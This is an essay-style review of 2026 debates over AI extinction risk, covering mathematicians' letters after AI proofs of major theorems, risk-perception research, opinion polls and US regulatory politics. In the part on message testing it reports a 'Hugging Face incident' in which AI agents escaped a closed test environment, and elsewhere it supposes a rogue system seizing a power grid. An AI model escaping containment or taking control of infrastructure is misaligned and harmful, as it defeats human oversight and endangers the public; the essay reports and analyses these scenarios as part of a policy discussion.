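Gowers had always worried more about climate change, and he knew he had thought much less about AI. He admits that part of him was avoiding the subject. He wondered how he could look at his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson if he believed AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years and he wasn't making a big effort to reduce that risk. Years earlier, he had likewise avoided Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian.

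Yoshua Bengio explained his own delay similarly, saying that researchers want to feel good about their work. Both accounts suggest that experts may neglect a warning because of what accepting it would demand of them. This is hard to detect in a survey, because someone who has avoided the arguments may sincerely report a low estimate of the danger.

In September 2026 Tsimerman asked Gowers to join the new institute's scientific advisory panel. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried to be and decided he should find out. At a conference dinner a few weeks later, Jessica Wang, another mathematician who has turned to AI safety, gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He read it within 24 hours and found it better than the reviews had led him to expect. He says he had been too lazy to read about the Hugging Face incident in detail, and when he did, he found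 parts of it disturbing.

Gowers now thinks of the debate about AI risk as having layers. The bottom layer is the objections people think of first, the next is the common rejoinders, the one after that is the answers to those rejoinders, and so on. He finds it disheartening when someone who denies climate change repeats a bottom-layer argument whose answer anyone could find in seconds, and he realised that his own arguments about AI had been of that kind. He thinks anyone who dismisses the risk for a bottom-layer reason needs an answer to the rejoinders, though he doesn't insist that the rejoinders are right.

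His objection about wants is the first layer of the argument. The usual reply is that a system can steer towards a result without wanting anything in the human sense. The next layer is Katja Grace's doubt that useful systems have to be relentless, and the one after that is the answer that companies train their systems to persist. A person who stops at the first layer never reaches the question informed people disagree about, which is how relentless useful systems will become.

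Supporters of mistaken theories also have replies to the standard objections, as Scott Alexander found when he read about Velikovsky, so the number of layers of replies doesn't show who is right. Knowing the replies mainly protects people from false confidence. It seems to have had that effect on Gowers, who went from dismissing the risk to being, in his words, "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position.

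Gowers thinks the stakes justify effort. He calculates that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8 billion). But nobody knows whether they can achieve such a reduction. Tsimerman himself accepts that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

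A request from a colleague and some weeks of reading shifted Gowers's view in 2026, though three hours with one of the best-known advocates had not shifted it much in 2025. In between, AI had also overtaken his own research. Gowers (2026) explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that his Cambridge group had been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove such theorems without those insights, and the speed of this change surprised the group. Any of these experiences could have made him more willing to listen, and his account isn't enough to separate their effects.

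### The letter from Fellows of the Royal Society

On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who belong to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. Ben Green of Oxford University announced the letter on Tao's blog. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) says people often ask whether such warnings are just hype from the AI companies. He thinks mathematicians can answer this better than most scientists because they can see the pace of development for themselves. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry. This restriction makes the signatures more informative, because the people who signed had one less obvious motive to exaggerate.

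The signatories begin with their own field. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) quotes their claim that in three months the leading models had gone from around the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions, and now worked "at the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject". This is the best-supported step in their argument, because the signatories are experts judging their own subject and the results of October and November went further. They may have exaggerated the speed a little, since the unit distance result, which many mathematicians thought good enough for the top journals, had come four months earlier.

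They then argue that people must assume a significant chance of superhuman ability after a similarly short time. Three months is weak evidence for a trend, but this forecast has done well, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis coming about two months later.

According to Times Higher Education, the signatories consider it "highly likely" that the same systems are comparably strong in other technical fields, including cybersecurity, the control of autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and targeted misinformation. Few mathematicians are experts in any of these fields. Mathematics is also easier for a machine to practise than some of them, because a computer can check proofs for a huge number of problems without doing anything in the physical world.

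Cybersecurity is similar, because a program can test almost instantly whether an attack on other software works. The hacking incidents in July support the comparison. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, where a clever plan may fail. Defector applies the same reasoning to physics, where experiments decide between theories. It reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (small pieces of text) without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. "Highly likely" therefore seems reasonable for cybersecurity but too strong for the whole list.

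The signatories conclude from these gains that warnings by former employees of AI companies "must not be dismissed as 'hype'". Calling something hype can mean that companies exaggerate what their systems can do, and the mathematical results are strong evidence against that. It can also mean that insiders exaggerate the danger. The results are much weaker evidence against this, because skill at mathematics does not show what a system will aim at. A system could produce the same proof of the Riemann hypothesis whether or not it was entirely obedient, so the proof would be almost no evidence about its aims.

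The results can still raise someone's estimate of extinction risk by making very powerful AI seem more likely, but not above the risk they already thought such AI would pose if it were built. Raising the estimate further would require evidence about how such systems behave or how well people can control them.

The argument is stronger as a warning about misuse. Cyberattacks, weapons and propaganda are dangerous even if AI does exactly what people tell it to. The signatories' concern for "humanity and civilisation" covers much more than extinction, although Green's announcement refers to existential risk.

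Finally, they call the situation an emergency because it may be too late to act by the time the wider public recognizes it. Their reasoning holds if the harm would be both sudden and hard to reverse. AI's success in mathematics can't show that the harm would be either, though it does show how quickly experts' expectations can become outdated.

The number of signatories soon rose to almost 200, and Luckhurst reports that another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. Concern therefore extends beyond a small fringe, but we can't tell how common it is because nobody has reported how many people read the letter and declined to sign. The signatories also didn't form their opinions independently. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on the same day that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, eight days before the letter. The signatories cite both AI's progress and the warnings of former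 employees, so outsiders cannot tell which influenced them more.

Tao's support may also have helped. One anonymous researcher told Coda Story that "the social pressure to agree with Terry Tao is really strong". This is a single remark, but it fits the finding that a famous name adds most to an argument when readers cannot settle their doubts by checking.

The Royal Society responded with a meeting on 29 October called "Mathematics in the age of AI". About 300 people attended at its London headquarters and 700 joined online. Green and his Oxford colleague Jon Keating convened it to look for a "constructive path" forward, and part of the discussion was about recent developments in number theory. Luckhurst thinks it is unclear whether the signatories had a conference in mind. Keating told the Guardian that the weeks of announcements had felt like a flood, according to a Greek account of the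 article, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος' *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026).

Other mathematicians in the same article talked mostly about their work, and their reactions don't imply any opinion about extinction. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, wept in October when OpenAI's papers solved, all at once, many of the problems he was working on. He recovered quickly, and compared himself to someone who loses a house and builds another just as beautiful. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, complained that the ideas are hard to find in the AI proofs she had examined.

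### Mathematicians who were not persuaded

Many mathematicians at the July congress were not worried about their jobs. A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 of them, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and was surprised to find many optimistic, at least about the near future. They most often described using AI to find techniques in unfamiliar parts of the literature. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, pays $200 a month for a system that fills gaps in his proofs and reviews his drafts, but he chooses the methods himself. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said that people feel less threatened by AI that searches than by AI that proves theorems, and that younger mathematicians are generally more anxious.

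Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, expects people to go on supplying new theories and frameworks while AI handles technical details. As AI gets stronger, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Mathematicians have done this before, and no longer count routine calculation as research. But redefinition makes Deng's prediction hard to refute, because mathematicians can relabel almost anything AI learns to do as a technical detail. Jordan Ellenberg made much the same forecast in a 2014 book, but he made an exception for machines that completely surpass human minds and end civilisation, which is the case disputed in the argument over extinction.

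The interviews took place before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so some of the optimists may have changed their minds since. They were also about AI's effect on mathematics, and someone optimistic about that could hold any view on the risk of extinction. The sample was small and informal, but it helps correct the impression from the September letters that the profession is in revolt.

Some of the strongest critics of AI companies object to them for other reasons. The number theorist Michael Harris has written critically about the mechanisation of mathematics for more than five years. In Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*, he describes an August conference in Utah where colleagues and students asked him, in effect, how to join the resistance. Some agreed with Max Weinreich, who argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics, or with Tasmin Chu, a graduate student who wants a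 moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems. Others paid for AI subscriptions, including all four colleagues Harris had lunch with one day. He thought it fair to say that almost everyone there hated the AI industry, whatever they felt about the technology.

When people predict a superintelligent mathematics machine, Harris asks who would build and operate it, where, how they would power it, and why. These questions about money and power would remain even if the machine were perfectly obedient. Nestor Guillen of New York University likewise told the Guardian that the threat comes from the companies rather than from AI itself. He suspects that they promote the idea of replacing people to raise their valuations. One of Harris's readers, who says he is a mathematician working on AI at Google, replied that in his experience the laboratories were not solving problems as a marketing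 gimmick, though he admitted that he and his colleagues had at first been overexcited by their results.

Guillen's suspicion is a good reason to discount companies' predictions about their products, but a weak reason to doubt the mathematical results, because people outside the companies have checked many of them. It also doesn't apply well to the Royal Society letter, whose organisers excluded at least some people with links to the industry.

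Harris's allies and people who fear extinction may still support similar policies. Chu's moratorium would restrict one use of AI, and Tsimerman welcomed the employees' letter asking for ways to slow AI development. Someone can want to restrain the companies to protect jobs or democracy without having changed their mind about extinction, so counting supporters of a slowdown would overstate how many mathematicians fear extinction.

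### The Fields medallists' letter

A declaration by 25 Fields medallists is easy to confuse with the Royal Society letter, also from September. They published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" on 11 September, and it had over 7,000 signatures within about a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The medallists used "misalignment" to mean a conflict between the AI companies' race to solve problems and the purpose of mathematics, not AI systems having the wrong goals. They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that mass-producing verdicts of true or false could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

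Gowers agreed with much of this but didn't sign, partly because he thinks some mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that. Tsimerman, whose attitude is similar, didn't sign either. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He pointed out that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed before, such as when computers began to assist with proofs.

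Tao helped write the declaration and also supports the Royal Society letter, so the two concerns are compatible. His public comments since then have mostly been about mathematics. In *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, Bumiller reports Tao's fear that young mathematicians will lose years of work, and that companies are using mathematics mainly to test their models. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Tao compared the method to strip-mining, which yields everything at once and leaves the land barren.

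The declaration attracted roughly ten times as many signatures in a week as the Royal Society letter did in two months. The fame of 25 Fields medallists probably explains some of the difference, and signing a letter is not a careful statement of belief. Even so, the difference suggests that mathematicians will act more readily over harm they can see happening to their own field than over a danger they have to infer.

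### Private conversations and a missing survey

One mathematician who contributed to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* makes the most direct claim to have changed colleagues' minds about extinction. They state their own view whenever the subject comes up and recommend Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They report that about 20 people they know have come to put the probability of doom above 5%. A year earlier, colleagues had responded with incredulous stares. In 2026 they still stared, but some also asked what they should do now.

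This is weak evidence that the conversations worked. The contributor doesn't report what the 20 people thought beforehand, and 5% is a low threshold. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of AI researchers put a similar risk at 10% or more. If mathematicians resemble AI researchers, about nine of the 20 may have been above 5% before the conversations. Some may also have agreed out of politeness, especially students talking to a professor. The contributor doesn't say how many conversations failed, or compare the results with the views of mathematicians who only followed the news that year.

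The contributor doubts that the method would work more widely. The speaker sometimes has to be forceful to keep people from drifting to more comfortable topics, and the conversations may succeed only because the other person already trusts the speaker. The point about trust at least fits what happened to Gowers, who began reading after a colleague's invitation and received the book from another mathematician at dinner. It also fits Michael Nielsen's observation that people hardly ever change their minds on the main question unless their friends do.

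Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of mathematicians about extinction risk. Harris believes that most mathematicians, at least in his area, largely share his view of the mechanisation of their subject, but his impression comes partly from people who sought him out because they had read his work. The AI Impacts surveys cover researchers who publish at AI conferences, few of whom are likely to be pure mathematicians.

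A useful survey would need a random sample, perhaps drawn from the members of a professional society, and separate questions about AI's ability, the harm to mathematics and the risk of extinction. Researchers would also have to question the same people again later. Even then, the only evidence the survey could provide of what mathematicians believed before May 2026 would be their memories, and people who have changed their minds often misremember what they used to think.

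## How do expert views differ from those of the public and politicians?

No such survey of mathematicians exists yet, but pollsters repeatedly asked the American public about extinction from AI in 2026. In the 1970s, psychologists began comparing how experts and lay people judge technological dangers, and their results give some idea of what to expect from the polls.

### Dread and death counts

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns and vaccinations. Some participants were experts, and the others were students or members of the League of Women Voters or a community club. According to *Rating the Risks*, each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky as that item.

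Slovic's team found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the team thought experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only moderately. Those ratings depended much more on how much people dreaded a hazard and how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal.

Students and League members ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of the 30, while the experts thought it much safer. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any given year. The experts described nuclear power in much the same terms as everyone else, as unfamiliar, uncontrollable and potentially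 catastrophic, but they didn't count those qualities as part of the risk.

Extinction from AI would have nearly all the qualities that frightened lay people, so this research predicts that the public will fear it more than experts do. But experts who measure risk by expected deaths may also have reason to worry. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people within a century should expect an average of four million deaths a year. By this measure, experts can dismiss the danger only if they think the probability is tiny.

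Later researchers doubted that experts and lay people differ so clearly. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine existing studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. Early studies had weak methods, and later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences. If most of the experts in a study are men, for example, and men generally worry less about technology, a gap between the experts and the public may be due to sex rather than expertise.

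There was especially little evidence on whether experts judge the size of risks more accurately than lay people. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, found only one earlier study that had tested this, and it had 15 experts from mixed fields. They compared insurance underwriters, who assess risks for a living, with university students. Both groups were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood, and Wright and colleagues questioned the common assumption that experts judge the size of risks better.

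Experts differ from the public in some ways, but they also disagree with each other. In 1987 specialists at the US Environmental Protection Agency put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems, while the public worried most about chemical waste and water pollution, according to Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions*. In *Intuitive toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) found large differences between toxicologists and lay people, but also between toxicologists in industry, universities and government. The toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people. AI researchers have a similar problem when they use laboratory tests on current systems to predict how future ones will behave.

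### Does skill with numbers bring people together?

Scientists often assume that the public underrates a danger because it doesn't understand the evidence. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested this assumption on climate change with a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk from 0 to 10. They also answered factual questions about science and 14 mathematical word problems. One problem was about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing a dollar more than the ball. (The ball costs five cents, though many people say ten.)

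People who scored higher on scientific knowledge and skill with numbers were very slightly less worried about climate change (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09), the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance explained the lack of concern. Values mattered far more. People who favoured social hierarchy and little interference with individuals rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, while people who favoured equality and collective action rated it at 7.4.

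The two camps were also further apart among people who scored higher on knowledge and numeracy. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among the others (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power was also wider among high scorers.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that people benefit from agreeing with those around them. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate may lose friends, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls global warming a hoax. Neither person's opinion noticeably affects the climate. People who are good at reasoning may therefore use that skill to defend the view that suits them. Kahan and colleagues offer this as a provisional explanation that needs experimental testing.

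The study provides little direct evidence about professional mathematicians. Nearly all of them would solve the bat-and-ball problem, so the test could not distinguish between them, and years of having their proofs corrected may teach them habits that a word problem doesn't measure. The correlations were also tiny, with the largest, −0.12, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in people's answers. But the study does undermine the idea that mathematical ability alone will bring people to agree about a disputed risk. The incentive it describes applies to mathematicians too, since one mathematician's opinion has little effect on whether AI kills everyone but may affect how colleagues treat them.

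This pattern would appear with AI only if opinions about AI became a sign of which group a person belongs to. In October 2025 that had hardly happened. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, found that political alignment had no significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. But a political gap has opened in concern about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. Nobody seems to have checked whether the gap is wider among people who are good with numbers.

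### Optimism and jobs

The best comparison of expert and public views on AI is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. The experts had written papers for or spoken at at least one of 21 conferences, which covered AI in business, policy and ethics as well as technical research.

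| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
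| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% |

Experts were generally much more optimistic about AI than the public, but they were just as worried about bias, slightly more worried about inaccurate information, and far more likely to expect truck drivers to lose out. Their optimism did not mean that they opposed regulation.

Rowe and Wright's objection about demographics applies here, because men and women gave very different answers. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. Giving men and women equal weight would lower the experts' figure from 56% to about 50%, still almost three times the public's. So sex explains only a little of the gap, though age, education and income may explain more. Experts' answers also varied by employer, as toxicologists'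 did. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business.

Experts are optimistic about AI even though they expect more use of it than the public does. Stanford HAI, a research institute that publishes an annual index of AI trends, reports that experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. Yet the public seems to expect more harm from AI.

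Public worry about AI's effect on jobs has grown since Pew's comparison. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Among people under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. General feeling about AI has been more stable. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same as in 2023, though up from 37% in 2021. Experts' general optimism may not have moved much either, since 57.5% of the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to be good for the country in spring 2026. Without a newer survey of experts on jobs, we can't tell whether the gap on that question has grown or closed.

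### Extinction

The large gap in optimism does not extend to concern about extinction. Early in 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans whether they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Overall, 41% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. This is an imperfect comparison between AI experts and everyone else, because the question covered any technology and someone who once sold phones could count as having worked in the industry. But it gives no sign that working in the industry makes people less concerned.

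Polls of the public also give very different figures depending on the wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults found that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

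These figures need not conflict. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could be concerned about it without calling it high. People also disagree about what "high" means. One sceptic in the 2023 debate project, whose group put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%, called 1% a high risk. It would also be a mistake to compare the 33% of the public with the 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, because the first is a share of people and the second is a median estimate of a probability.

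Closer comparisons have produced opposite results. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which American voters rated society-wide risks from AI as more likely and more serious than experts did. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, however, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 35%, compared with 62% for experts.

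In the ABC poll, extinction came last of the five dangers reported, although the research on dread predicted that it would frighten people more than ordinary harms. Far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), weakening people's ability to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing inequality (54%). People may need to believe in a danger before they can dread it, and Slovic's participants rated hazards that already existed.

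The public also resembles many researchers in worrying more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Seventeen of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 thought misuse was the bigger danger.

### What persuades the public

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines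 in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would fit the critics' claim. However, the result was borderline after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

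This is good evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't make a person worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. A committee that spends an hour on superintelligence has an hour less for biased hiring software, regardless of how voters feel about either.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, based on existing research and a test with 1,063 people, that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. Some of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI safety, so they have a reason to care which message works, though not an obvious reason to prefer this answer.

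In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages on groups of liberal and conservative men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round the firm replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents escaped a closed test environment. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and people who had dismissed catastrophe as scaremongering now found it plausible.

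The groups were small, and the firm made other changes between rounds, including openly admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The incident may therefore have had less effect than the firm claims. Still, the result resembles what Gates and Burns found among AI researchers, who preferred evidence from existing systems to philosophical argument, so the preference for demonstrations doesn't seem to be limited to technical people.

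Talks can also change people's minds, at least if they haven't heard the arguments before. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after Nate Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

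Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and some listeners may have given the answer they thought he wanted. But the pattern is what we would expect from Bayes' rule, since an argument that people already know is not new evidence and should not change their views again. It also fits Field's experiment, in which short readings barely changed the answers of AI experts. If this explanation is right, familiarity with the arguments may matter more than expertise, and experts who had never heard them might change their views as much as anyone else.

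### What politicians respond to

Researchers have studied politicians' views of AI much less than those of experts or the public, as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* points out. Politicians' actions are easier to observe but rarely reveal their reasons.

Politicians have at least paid attention to experts' warnings. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that extinction from AI had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. These discussions followed both the one-sentence statement that leading scientists signed in May and the release of ChatGPT, so the statement may not have caused them. The Royal Society letter of September 2026 went to a scientific academy, and its clearest result so far has been a conference.

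Voters' influence is easier to see. Before the US congressional elections of November 2026, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. These issues are close to the public's priorities. In the ABC poll, about twice as many people worried about jobs as about extinction, and two thirds opposed building more data centres.

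The Democrats won both houses. The publication Transformer judged that AI had probably not decided many races, but that campaign groups backed by the AI industry had done badly and those favouring safety rules had done well. It thought strong legislation had become much more likely. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". He met technology leaders at the White House in September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Some of the same leaders were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but he refused. He said a slowdown would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

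Someone who believed in a 10% chance of extinction could still oppose an American slowdown because they expected China to build the same systems a little later. The natural remedy is an international agreement, and most of the conservative men who raised this worry in the Engagious groups supported one. Voters in general put less weight on the race. About eight in ten told AP-NORC pollsters that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

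In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require the leading laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block dangerous training runs, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

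David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes companies bending the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford compliance staff that a small rival can't, and a company in second place gains if the leader has to wait. But the waiting period and the power to block training would apply mainly to Anthropic and its largest competitors. The charge is a reason to check which companies each rule would burden, and it has no bearing on whether the danger exists. It may still succeed politically, since 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

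### Is the probability of extinction guesswork?

Some people who take AI's dangers seriously think politicians should ignore researchers' probability estimates. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, complained that AI researchers were assigning probabilities to something they had no framework for estimating. It compared the habit to the culture of venture capital, where investors fund ten fantastical plans in the hope that one succeeds. Echoing Gary Marcus, it added that most of these researchers know very little about the fields from which they expect disaster to come.

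The article says extinction may be "a very real risk" but calls it an unhelpful way to think about AI. It suggests asking instead what would happen if a rogue system took over the electricity grid of the Pacific Northwest and locked everyone out. Engineers can study how likely that is and what would prevent it.

Much of this criticism is fair. In surveys of AI researchers, those who have barely thought about the question give the same 5% estimate as those who have thought about it, which is consistent with guessing. But a government that refuses to use a number still has to judge the risk, and doing nothing could also be a mistake.

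The objection matters more for expensive policies. Suppose a legislator can't tell whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 10%. The expected number of deaths is then anywhere from 8 million to 800 million, which is too wide a range for precise calculation. Outside testing of new models can be justified without a precise estimate, because it would also catch systems that help people hack a power grid. Halting all development for decades would be enormously expensive, and a legislator who wanted to justify it by the risk of extinction would need much better reasons to believe the higher figure.

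Voters seem to have reached a similar position without any calculation. In the Engagious groups, people supported specific rules, such as a duty to report incidents and a way to shut systems down, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.
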